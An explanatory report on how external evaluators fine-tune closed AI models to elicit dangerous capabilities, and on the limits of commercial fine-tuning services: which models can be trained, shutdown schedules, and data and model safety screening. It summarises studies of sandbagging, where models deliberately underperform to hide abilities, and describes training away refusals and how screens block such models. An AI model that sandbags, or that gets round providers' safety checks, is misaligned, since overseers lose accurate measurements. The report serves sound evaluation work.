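# Limits of commercial fine-tuning services for external capability evaluators

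## Why evaluators fine-tune models, and how a commercial service does it

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a small, purpose-made set of examples. This changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it predicts what comes next in a text. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service for their closed models, whose weights stay on the developer's or a cloud partner's servers. The customer sends examples, and the provider runs the training and hosts the result. Businesses mostly buy this service to give a model a consistent tone or format, or to teach it a narrow skill.

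External evaluators fine-tune a model to find out how well it can perform at its best. They are people and organisations outside the developer, such as government institutes, non-profits and university groups, that measure what a model can do, often focusing on dangerous abilities. Getting the best performance out of a model, by prompting, tools or training, is called capability elicitation. The British government's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, justifies this work as a guard against underestimating models. Suppose a model completes 40% of a set of tasks with an evaluator's prompts, but would have completed 65% with the best available method. The 25-point difference is the elicitation gap, and it is hard to deal with because nobody observes the 65% directly. According to *The Elicitation Game*, a comparison of elicitation methods, people have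 also drawn hidden abilities out of models long after release.

### What a prompt can miss

The most obvious reason a model scores below its ability is refusal. Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests, and a test of dangerous ability consists largely of such requests. A refusal scores zero even if the model could have done the task. In its guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024), a non-profit that tests frontier models, classified failed runs by how easily more work would fix them. It counted refusals as "spurious" failures, which a small amount of fine-tuning would probably remove. Failures with no obvious fix, such as wrong reasoning about a hard technical concept, counted as "real". Some evaluators get a helpful-only model from the developer, a version trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. An evaluator without one has to fine-tune the public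 model to stop refusing.

A model can also fail because it is unfamiliar with the test's conventions. METR's list of spurious failures includes answering in the wrong format, waiting for a human to confirm a step when no human is there, and fetching web pages by typed command when a browsing tool is available. Fine-tuning on a few examples of correct tool use teaches the model these conventions without teaching it the subject being tested. METR's list dates from the time of GPT-4, and METR described its sorting of failures as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses". Newer models have had far more practice with common tools, so this is probably a weaker reason to fine-tune than it was, except where an evaluator has built unusual tools.

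The third cause is sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms to conceal what it can do. Researchers study it by training models to hide an ability and then trying to recover it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained open models of about seven billion weights to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to restore the full ability without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the lost performance. Recovering it on a multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples. When the researchers had no good demonstrations but could recognise a good answer, simple reinforcement learning still recovered most of the lost performance, provided the model's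 initial attempts were not too weak. Training on bad demonstrations limited the score, however many they used.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarial test. One team at the AI Security Institute and its partners prepared five models, some of them sandbagging, and a second team had to find out which. With 160 person-hours of prompting, reading transcripts and probing the models' internal activity, the second team classified one of the five correctly. With training allowed, it still classified only two correctly, because training sometimes improved the honest models too. But one correct demonstration from the test itself restored full performance in every sandbagging model. That result matters most to an evaluator who needs the score but not a verdict on the model's honesty.

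The type of demonstration made a large difference. Training the models not to refuse did nothing against the sandbagging, and neither did demonstrations from tasks on which the models were not sandbagging. Greenblatt and colleagues, by contrast, had found that demonstrations for one kind of problem unlocked others, even behind different passwords. The results probably differ because Taylor and colleagues' first team was trying to beat the testers and could make a model underperform selectively. If so, a cautious evaluator should train on examples close to the dangerous task, which are the examples a commercial provider is least likely to accept. Taylor and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness of both experiments, which is that an artificial password lock may be easier to undo than sandbagging that arises from a model's own goals.

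Imitating demonstrations is also limited because a model's best strategy may be one that no human would demonstrate, as Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out. In one set of research-engineering tests, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training such an agent to copy a person could make it worse. This is the main argument for letting the model try its own approaches and rewarding the ones that work.

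Fine-tuning may create an ability that the model did not have before, and whether that undermines the measurement depends on the threat. If somebody could steal the weights, or if ordinary customers can fine-tune the model themselves, then an ability that a little training adds is part of the risk and counts under METR's guidelines. If the model will only ever answer prompts through a guarded interface, the score after fine-tuning may overstate what users can get it to do, though it still helps to rule out the possibility that the model is hiding abilities.

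### The GPT-4 test of 2023

Evaluators and developers have known about the problem for years. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, access to several versions of the model. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself to new servers without help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, ARC could not fine-tune the model and did not have access to the version OpenAI deployed.

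ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at the task. In the document that accompanied the release, OpenAI qualified this finding. It said that fine-tuning for the task could change the result, and that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reach "a reliable judgement".

It is unclear how much the missing fine-tuning mattered. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), from the same evaluation team, compared an early GPT-4 with the release version, which OpenAI had trained further for helpfulness and harmlessness. The release version completed a few more tasks. This is weak evidence that the extra training helped, because OpenAI says the release version also had a longer context, meaning it could take in more text at once. Also, nobody had trained either version specifically for these tasks.

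OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5, an older model, five months after releasing GPT-4. OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) reports that thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models through the service by April 2024.

### The methods on sale

All these services rest on the same loop. A training program gives the model an example and computes a loss, a number that is high when the model did badly. It then computes the gradient, which states for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly, and shifts the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

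new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of each step. The batch size is the number of examples used to compute each step, and an epoch is one pass through all the examples.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), each example is a prompt with a correct answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that answer, so training makes the model more likely to write it. Preference optimisation uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The common variant is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which OpenAI's *Model optimization* recommends for things like the tone of chat messages. In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the model writes its own answers, a grader (a program or another model) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so the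 model needs no answer to copy. OpenAI restricts RFT to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

Fine-tuning can keep a model's original weights fixed and train only a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to a large weight matrix W, giving W + BA. If W is 10,000 by 10,000, it holds 100 million numbers, while a B with 8 columns and an A with 8 rows together hold 160,000. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) cites a test on GPT-3 in which LoRA cut the number of trained weights by four orders of magnitude and appeared to perform as well as full fine-tuning. Adapters also suit a company with many customers, since it can keep one copy of the base model and store a small file for each customer.

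### One job from start to finish

OpenAI's service is a good example of the usual process, though the company closed it to new users in 2026 and is winding it down. The steps below follow its 2026 documentation.

The evaluator prepares a text file with one example per line, each containing a prompt and the desired answer or tool call. OpenAI requires at least 10 examples, recommends starting with 50 good ones, and advises holding some back from training to compare the trained model with the original. The evaluator uploads the file and receives an identifier for it. An automatic check called training-data screening can then reject the file before training starts.

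If the file passes, the evaluator creates a job by naming the base model, the file and the training method. For supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator chooses three settings: the number of epochs, the batch size, and a multiplier on the learning rate that the provider has picked. OpenAI's worked example trains a small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to call a weather tool. With ten examples, ten epochs and a batch size of one, the job made 100 updates and took about fifteen minutes.

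While the job runs, the customer can follow its status and measurements such as the loss on held-back examples. The service saves a checkpoint, which is a usable copy of the model, after every epoch, but keeps only the last three. The customer can use an earlier checkpoint if the model improved at first and then began to memorise its examples. After training, the provider runs a safety check on the fine-tuned model and can block its use. A model that passes gets a name beginning with "ft:", and the evaluator sends it prompts under that name as with any other model.

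### What stays with the provider

The customer never sees the weights, before or after training. The service also hides the gradients and the training code, including the formula for the loss and the rule that turns gradients into updates. If a training run achieves nothing, the evaluator has only the examples, three settings and a few curves to work out why.

An evaluator who has the model's weights faces none of these restrictions. They can write their own loss, train all the weights or an adapter of any size, pause training to inspect the model, and use any data they like. Chan and colleagues note that this route avoids the filters on hosted services, but that such filters may be easy to get around. The evaluator can also read and alter the model's internal activity while it runs. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes two ways of doing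 this to restore hidden ability, but acknowledges that anyone with the access they require could already use supervised fine-tuning. The evaluator must supply the hardware and expertise, however, and this option is normally unavailable for closed models.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to a model. Black-box access means sending prompts and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds some view of the internals and "unfiltered fine-tuning" on the evaluator's own data. White-box access adds full gradients and activations, and fine-tuning with a custom loss. A commercial service falls between black-box and grey-box access because it lets customers fine-tune on their own data but filters that data.

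Part of the restriction is a business choice. In 2024 OpenAI also sold "assisted" fine-tuning, in which its staff worked with a customer and used additional settings and other adapter-type methods that the self-serve product did not offer. Greenblatt and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues held the weights of the models in their experiments on hidden ability, so their results show what training can recover under much better conditions than a paying customer gets.

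An evaluator who uses a commercial service faces five obstacles, roughly in this order. The provider may not offer fine-tuning for the model the evaluator wants to test. If it does, its screening may reject the hazardous examples the evaluation needs, or its safety check may block the model trained on them. Supervised fine-tuning offers only a few settings and little information about what went wrong. Reinforcement fine-tuning, where available, works only with the models and graders the provider supports. The evaluator also has to pay commercial prices and give sensitive test material to the company whose model is being tested.

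## Finding a model that can be fine-tuned

An evaluator new to fine-tuning had few models to choose from in December 2026. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, which run to 23 November, announce supervised fine-tuning for four Gemini 3 generation models, all from the smaller and cheaper Flash line. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* listed reinforcement fine-tuning for one of them as of 15 June. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Anthropic model as of 30 July, and that model dates from March 2024. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new users in May. Microsoft, which also sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry platform, planned to close most of its fine-tuning to new customers in October. None of these services listed the newest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic for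 fine-tuning.

| Service | Models open to training | Method | Who can use it | Newest listed model left out | Date of the provider's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | Supervised | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 | GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI, 18 November 2026 |
| OpenAI models on Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4.1 family, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | Supervised; preference for all but GPT-4o mini | Existing customers | GPT-6.1 Sol | Microsoft, 9 June 2026 |
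| Same | o4-mini | Reinforcement | Existing customers | Same | Microsoft, 9 June 2026 |
| Same | GPT-5 | Reinforcement | Customers Microsoft approves | Same | Microsoft, 30 May 2026 |
| Google Cloud | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Flash-Lite | Supervised | Google Cloud customers | Gemini 4 Neon | Google Cloud, 23 November 2026 |
| Same | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Reinforcement (preview) | Google Cloud customers | Same | Google Cloud, 15 June 2026 |
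| Anthropic models on Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Supervised | AWS customers | Claude Fable 5.2 | AWS, 30 July 2026 |
| Mistral models on Microsoft Foundry | Mistral Large (November 2024), Mistral Nemo, Ministral 3B | Supervised | Foundry customers | Mistral Large 3 | Microsoft, 5 May 2026 |
| xAI models on Microsoft Foundry | None | – | – | Grok 4.7 | Microsoft, 5 May 2026 |

Providers revise these lists every few weeks, so an evaluator should check them again before planning a study around any row.

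### OpenAI's timetable

OpenAI announced the closure on 7 May 2026 and is carrying it out in stages. The dates for its older models come from the 3 August version of OpenAI's *Deprecations*, and the rest come from the 18 November version.

- **7 May 2026:** Organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job could no longer start one.
- **2 July 2026:** Organisations that had not sent a prompt to a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days also lost the ability to train.
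- **23 October 2026:** OpenAI's shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two older models.
- **6 January 2027:** The remaining customers can no longer start new jobs.
- **14 January 2027:** GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini shut down, along with every fine-tuned version of them.

The July rule is a poor fit for evaluators because they tend to work in bursts. A business that runs a fine-tuned model in its product sends it prompts every day, but a university group might train a model for one study, publish, and not use it again for a year. A group that last used its model before 3 May lost access on 2 July, although a single prompt after the announcement would have preserved it. It is unclear whether OpenAI still applies the 60-day test to the remaining customers.

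The October shutdown of o4-mini ended reinforcement fine-tuning on OpenAI's own service. In May, a customer noted in the developer forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that supervised training was available only for the GPT-4.1 family and reinforcement training only for o4-mini. By 18 November OpenAI had dropped o4-mini from its list of coming shutdowns, which is consistent with the shutdown having gone ahead on schedule.

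The last two dates are eight days apart, so an evaluator who trains GPT-4.1 on the final permitted day will have about a week to test the result. OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October, three months ahead. Its stated policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. It gives no reason for the shorter notice here.

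OpenAI explained the closure in an email to developers, which said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 "are much better at following instructions and formats than prior models", according to the software company Tessl. Its reasons for retiring old models are similarly commercial. It wants to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose the right model. When it announced an earlier round of retirements in September 2025, it also mentioned declining usage. Customers have guessed at other motives. One guessed in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, another forum thread, that the company wanted to save money, and others suspected a shortage of computing power.

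The explanation is reasonable for most businesses, but it covers only part of what evaluators need. When a model follows instructions better, evaluators gain less from teaching it the conventions of a test. But better instruction-following doesn't stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, and it may make no difference if the model is hiding an ability. To address these two problems, evaluators need to train GPT-5.5 as much as they needed to train GPT-4.

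### Microsoft's longer schedule

Microsoft's service will outlast OpenAI's if Microsoft keeps to the schedule it published in June. Existing Microsoft customers can keep training the GPT-4.1 family until at least 14 April 2027 and use the resulting models until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI switches off its own fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models. For o4-mini, Microsoft's customers can train until at least 16 April 2027 and use their models until 16 October 2027, almost a year after OpenAI's shutdown date.

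These dates apply only to existing customers. For everyone else, training ends when the base model retires, which Microsoft scheduled for 14 October 2026 for GPT-4.1 and 16 October for o4-mini. The deadline was earlier for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. In February, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026), in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, gave customers until 31 March to start fine-tuning them.

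The definition of an existing customer may unexpectedly exclude some teams in large institutions. Microsoft lets an Azure subscription continue deploying a deprecated model only if that subscription has deployed the same model version before. A new subscription does not inherit access from others in the same organisation. If Microsoft applies the same test to training, a government institute that tuned GPT-4.1 last year under one team's subscription could not tune it under a new subscription for another project, and having tuned GPT-4.1 would not entitle the institute to train o4-mini.

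Microsoft has moved its dates before. In the February post, it promised GPT-4o training until at least the end of September 2026, and by June its schedule gave 1 April 2027. Microsoft said it had granted an earlier extension for fine-tuned GPT-4o because not every customer had the capacity to retrain and re-test in the few months left. That reason is also commercial, but in this case it helps evaluators.

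Foundry also has the only public offer to train a GPT-5 model. On 30 May 2026 Microsoft announced reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 at "gated GA", which appears to mean a finished product that customers need approval to use. The June schedule of fine-tuned models did not list GPT-5, so Microsoft had not set a separate end date for it. Under Microsoft's general rule, training continues at least until the base model retires, which for GPT-5 is 6 February 2027. An outside evaluator can apply for access, but it is unclear whether Microsoft would approve a customer who wants to test GPT-5 for dangerous abilities.

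### Google, Anthropic and the others

Google was expanding its fine-tuning service while OpenAI was closing its own. In the spring of 2026, Google offered no fine-tuning for Gemini 3 models. A customer asked on Google's developer forum, *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, because their product ran on a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro that Google planned to shut down on 17 June. In March, the code examples in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* still used Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash.

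Google offered reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash by 15 June, and soon after released a preview of supervised fine-tuning for 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Flash-Lite. In September it added reinforcement jobs to its web console, also as a preview. Supervised fine-tuning became generally available in October, when Google also added 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.8 Flash followed on 20 November. An evaluator with no previous account can therefore use both main methods through Google, whereas OpenAI and Microsoft no longer offer them to newcomers without special approval.

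However, that forum customer had been tuning a Pro model, from the larger of Google's two main lines, and the only Gemini 3 models that Google lets customers fine-tune are Flash and Flash-Lite models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still in preview in November and could not be fine-tuned. Google also released four Gemini 4 models in October and November, named Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon. Google Cloud described their features at length when it released them but did not mention fine-tuning.

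Anthropic offers less fine-tuning than any of these companies. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced in November that all customers could fine-tune the model, and called Bedrock the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* promoted the service as a way to give the model specialised business knowledge. More than a year and a half later, Claude 3 Haiku was still the only Claude model on AWS's list of models that customers can fine-tune. Neither company's announcement explains why fine-tuning is limited to this model. Bedrock customers can also train several of Amazon's own Nova models, including Nova Pro and Nova 2 Lite, and some of Meta's Llama models. An evaluator with suitable hardware gains little from access to Llama through Bedrock, because they can download the weights and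 train them without a paid service.

Microsoft listed three Mistral models for supervised fine-tuning in May 2026, the largest of which dates from November 2024. Foundry also sells Mistral Large 3 and several of xAI's Grok models, but none of these were on the list.

### From release to first fine-tuning

For models that become trainable, the wait has ranged from under a month to almost ten months. The release dates below are general release dates for the Gemini models and version dates for the others.

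| Model | Released | First public fine-tuning | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 7 March 2024 | July 2024 (preview) | About 4 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | May 2026 (reinforcement, approved Microsoft customers) | Over 9 months |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | By 15 June 2026 (reinforcement) | At most 27 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | None by 23 November 2026 | Over 100 days so far |
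| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September 2026 | 20 November 2026 (supervised) | 79 days |

The lag between a model's release and the availability of fine-tuning depends on whether previews count. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock (Preview)* (2024) announced the preview in July 2024, but the service became generally available only in November, nearly eight months after the model's release. Google Cloud released Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, and supervised fine-tuning for it left preview exactly five months later. A preview is usually good enough for research if the evaluator can get access.

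The wait for fine-tuning on OpenAI's models has grown. Microsoft was advertising reinforcement training for o4-mini around the time of its Build conference in May 2025, about a month after the model came out. Fine-tuning for GPT-5 took more than nine months to arrive and came with an approval process. GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 were on sale through Foundry by June 2026, but neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has announced fine-tuning for any of them. GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, two weeks before OpenAI began closing its fine-tuning service, which left little time to add it.

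Other models that have never had a public fine-tuning service include Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Gemini 4 models and, at least up to July 2026, every Claude released after Claude 3 Haiku. The Gemini 4 models may still get one, since the oldest of them had been out for only six weeks in late November. Anthropic seems less likely to offer fine-tuning for one of its recent models, since it has gone two years without doing so.

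Many evaluators want to test a model before its release, while the developer can still change its plans. Commercial services don't allow this, even when the lag is short, because they only sell models that are already public. A longer lag means that the model is out of date before anyone can train it. When Google made 3.8 Flash trainable on 20 November, all four Gemini 4 models were already out, and Google had published advice on moving from 3.8 Flash to one of them. OpenAI gave notice that it would retire GPT-5 from its own service on 11 June 2026, 12 days after Microsoft announced that customers could train it.

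### Testing an older or smaller model

The evaluator therefore ends up training a different model from the one people are worried about. Suppose the newest model completes 50% of a set of hacking tasks with good prompting, and nobody outside the company can train it. An older model from the same developer completes 20% with prompting and 35% after fine-tuning. None of these three scores is a good substitute for the one that matters, the newest model's score after fine-tuning, which could be 52% or 80%. The older model's 15-point gain is some evidence, but it is uncertain how much of that gain would carry over to the newest model.

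The substitute is often smaller as well as older. AWS introduced Claude 3 Haiku as Anthropic's most compact model, and Google's trainable models all come from its lighter lines. A small model may lack the knowledge for a difficult task however well it is trained, so a low score after fine-tuning is poor evidence about what a large model can do. On OpenAI's own service, customers can no longer train a reasoning model now that o4-mini has been retired, although most of the newest models are reasoning models.

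The models whose abilities most need testing tend to be ones that outside evaluators can't fine-tune. For example, Google sells versions of Argon, Carbon and Neon for defensive cybersecurity work only to approved customers, which suggests it considers their hacking abilities sensitive. An evaluator who wants to know how good those abilities could become with fine-tuning has to use a Gemini 3 Flash model instead.

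How much this matters depends on the threat. When a developer closes its fine-tuning service for the newest model, criminals can't use it either, which removes a real route to misuse. But an evaluator worried about stolen weights or hidden abilities still has to fine-tune that exact model or have the developer do it.

Before asking a developer for time with a newer model, an evaluator can still use an older one to check the training examples for problems and estimate how many are needed.

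### Results that nobody can repeat

A fine-tuned closed model exists only on the provider's servers, so it stops working when the provider retires the base model. After that, nobody can run it again to check a surprising score or try it on a better test.

After OpenAI's January shutdown, this will be true of every study that fine-tuned a GPT model through OpenAI's self-serve service, except any whose models OpenAI keeps running by special arrangement. OpenAI says developers may in some cases be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, and directs them to its sales team. It is unclear whether this option covers fine-tuned versions.

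Independent checking became difficult well before the models disappeared. Suppose a university group published a result from fine-tuned GPT-4.1 in early 2026, along with all its training data. A second group that had never used the service could not repeat the training after 7 May, even though GPT-4.1 was still on sale to everyone. Only existing customers could, and they are a small, accidental selection of the people who might want to check the result. Some of them can still use Foundry until at least April 2027, but a different score there would be hard to interpret, because the two services may train differently and neither service's training code is public.

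OpenAI's suggested replacements do not solve this. OpenAI recommended replacing a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano with the ordinary GPT-5.4 nano, and a fine-tuned o4-mini with GPT-5.6 Terra. A business can switch if the newer model does the job well enough without fine-tuning, but an evaluator who switches changes both the model and the method, so the new score cannot confirm or refute the old one.

While the model still works, the evaluator can at least save the training file, the settings, the exact name of the base model and the complete outputs from both the original and the fine-tuned version. Other people can then re-score the outputs and look for mistakes in the original scores, though they can't ask the model new questions. Running the same experiment on a model with downloadable weights also helps. The result provides little evidence about the closed model, but anyone with the hardware can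 repeat the experiment as long as someone keeps a copy of the files.

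## Training on hazardous material when the provider screens data and models

After finding a trainable model, an evaluator has to get the training data accepted. Suppose they want to know how much GPT-4.1 could help someone break into a computer network, and they have 300 hacking tasks with expert solutions. The provider checks the training data before training and the model afterwards, and can stop the work at either point. Both checks are meant to prevent customers from producing a model that helps with dangerous tasks, which is close to what this evaluator is trying to make.

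### The two checks

OpenAI automatically screens every training file "for product safety reasons", according to its *Reinforcement fine-tuning*. Screening starts when the customer creates a job, not when they upload the file, and takes longer for large files. An evaluator therefore has to try training on a file to find out whether it is acceptable. In reinforcement fine-tuning, OpenAI also screens the test file, which contains the examples the customer holds back to measure progress. An evaluator would naturally put questions from the real test in this file, and those may be their most hazardous material.

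When OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in 2023, it said it screened training data with its Moderation API, a public service that labels text by type of harm, and with a system built on GPT-4. It is unclear what OpenAI uses now. Customers whose files fail get a standard message, which several have posted in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*. According to the message, the file either contains "too many examples" that violate OpenAI's usage policies or attempts to create outputs that violate them. "Too many" implies that OpenAI tolerates some, but the message doesn't give the limit.

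OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories in which OpenAI tests a model after training. They include several kinds of hate, harassment, self-harm and sexual content, as well as violence, propaganda, sensitive data, advice that breaks OpenAI's policies, and "illicit" content, meaning instructions for illegal acts. Each category has its own pass threshold. If too many of the model's answers in one category fail, OpenAI blocks the customer from using the model at all and tells them which categories were responsible.

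Microsoft runs a similar pair of checks on the OpenAI models it sells. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes a check of the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. After training, an automated system holds a simulated conversation with the model and measures how often the model produces the same four kinds of content. That document covers only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, but in April 2026 Microsoft described the checks again without limiting them to particular models. According to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*, a customer who pauses a job early gets a usable checkpoint only after the safety evaluation.

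| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Check on the data | Automatic screening against the usage policies | Automatic check for four harm types |
| Check on the model | 13 categories, each with a pass threshold | Simulated conversation, same four harm types |
| What a customer learns when the data fails | A standard message with two possible grounds | The harm types, and in some cases sample line numbers |
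| What a customer learns when the model fails | The categories | The harm types |
| Can the customer change the thresholds? | OpenAI sets them in advance | No |
| Does the customer pay for a failed job? | No, according to one customer | No |

Neither company's list names biology, chemistry or hacking. OpenAI's "illicit" category probably covers much of what evaluators work on, but evaluators can't tell from the documentation how either company would treat a particular set of examples, so they have to submit the file to find out.

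### A model that no longer refuses

Evaluators often fine-tune a model to remove its refusals, but OpenAI's check on the finished model appears to count it as a failure when the model no longer refuses. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error*, customers reported a fault in a test named "refusals_v3", which OpenAI ran separately for categories such as hate, illicit and sexual content. The name suggests that OpenAI sends the model harmful requests and counts how often it refuses.

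Suppose, using invented numbers, that the test contains 100 requests for illegal instructions and a model must refuse at least 90 to pass. The public model refuses 97 and would pass. The evaluator's version refuses only 5, as intended, so OpenAI blocks it. OpenAI suggests that customers use the list of failed categories to decide what to retrain. This suits a company whose customer-service model has unintentionally become less safe, but an evaluator who followed the advice would be training the model to refuse again.

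The conflict is less severe for an evaluator who only wants to teach the model a test's tools or answer format, since a model that still refuses harmful requests should pass the provider's screening. Fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident, though, so the model could still fail.

Providers justify screening partly by that risk of accidents. In 2023 OpenAI said that it screened data to preserve the default model's safety features. A January 2024 policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reported that a small amount of training on harmful examples made models more willing to help with many kinds of harmful request, including kinds that the training data did not contain. The brief also warned that customers can weaken a model's safeguards without meaning to, and that no remedy is guaranteed to work. A provider therefore can't easily treat an evaluator's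 file as a narrow exception, because a model that has learned to answer questions about one hazard may well answer questions about others.

The provider of a self-serve system also has no good way to find out who a customer is. A government institute and a criminal could upload the same file, and if the provider accepted it, each would have a working model under their own account. Rejecting both would prevent the institute from making its measurement, while accepting both could give the criminal a dangerous tool. Because criminals may be among the customers, it is reasonable for the provider to keep its exact thresholds private, even though honest customers then have to guess what will be accepted.

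Screening misses some harmful data and rejects some harmless data. But a more accurate screen would not help the evaluator with 300 hacking tasks, because the file does contain the kind of data the screen is meant to catch. They need an exemption, which developers grant by private agreement, if at all.

### What customers report

Most public information about how the checks work in practice comes from complaints on developer forums. These anecdotes can't show how often the checks go wrong, because people whose files pass have no reason to post and readers can't inspect the data behind a complaint. They are more useful as a list of problems an evaluator might encounter.

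Customers commonly complain that OpenAI's public Moderation API, which its support staff have recommended for checking data in advance, doesn't predict whether a fine-tuning file will be accepted. *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* describes a file that OpenAI rejected even though the customer had run every example through the API and it had flagged almost nothing. The customer asked whether the training check was stricter or added up risk across the whole file, but OpenAI didn't answer in the thread. *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't* (Cohen, 2024) reports the same problem at Microsoft, whose check found violence in data that Cohen had filtered with OpenAI's tool.

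Results also seem to vary between models and over time. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, one customer said that OpenAI accepted a file for GPT-3.5 but rejected it for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Another complained that a data set was blocked a month after they prepared it. A third customer, in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, had trained GPT-4.1 mini twice with the same data, settings and random seed. The first model passed OpenAI's check and the later one failed. OpenAI replied that it had released an update to prevent this, so that fault may be gone. A file that only sometimes passes is a serious problem for an evaluator who wants to compare how much fine-tuning adds to two models, or to repeat a measurement six months later.

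Approval to change the content filters on a deployed model may not cover fine-tuning. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025) describes a fine-tuning job that failed because some of the data contained violence, even though the organisation already had Microsoft's approval to change the filters on its deployed models. Ayala wrote that these examples were essential to the classifier her organisation was building, and asked whether the approval could extend to training. No answer appears under her question, but according to Microsoft's documentation, the thresholds for fine-tuning are fixed and have no connection to a customer's own filter settings. An evaluator who has negotiated unfiltered access to a model's answers should therefore ask separately about training.

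The case most like an evaluator's comes from an academic who was training GPT-4o mini to classify political speech. The data contained crude language, and OpenAI rejected it. Support staff advised removing the offending examples, but the rejection message hadn't identified them, and the researcher pointed out that a model trained on the reduced data couldn't be compared with the others in the study. The researcher then tried a public benchmark of political tweets, and OpenAI rejected that too. A request for an exemption had gone unanswered for almost three weeks when the researcher last mentioned it.

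*Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions* (2025) is the only published account to compare with the forum posts. It tests whether fine-tuning can teach models when to bend a rule, using ten everyday scenarios about matters such as customer service and academic integrity. The researchers kept their training sets for OpenAI to 50 responses to reduce the risk of rejection. OpenAI still accepted only about half of the scenarios (the paper gives the number as four in one place and five in another) and did not say which examples were at fault. The researchers guessed that it rejected one about traffic violations because of the physical danger. Google let them train Gemini 2.5 Flash on all ten. The paper is better evidence than a forum post because it describes the scenarios and how the researchers built the training sets. It doesn't show that Google would accept hazardous data, since none of the scenarios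 was hazardous.

Failed jobs at least tend to waste time rather than money. In *How do I get my $500 back for fine tuning usage?*, a customer posting as thomas11 demanded a refund after OpenAI blocked a model for harassment. He said the data taught a programming language and contained no harassment. OpenAI's support system told him that he had never been charged for the job.

### Deleting or replacing the flagged examples

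An evaluator whose training file fails the provider's screening will usually delete the hazardous examples or replace them with harmless ones. How much this hurts the measurement depends on why the evaluator wanted to fine-tune.

Evaluators who want to train a model to stop refusing lose nearly all their useful data to screening, because the examples that teach a model to comply with dangerous requests are themselves dangerous requests with helpful answers. Training on ordinary questions only improves the model at something it was already willing to do. Even if the training file passed, a model that had learned to comply might fail the provider's check of the finished model. Refusals are at least easy to see. An evaluator can read the transcripts and report that the model declined, say, 60 of 200 tasks, so nobody mistakes those failures for a lack of ability.

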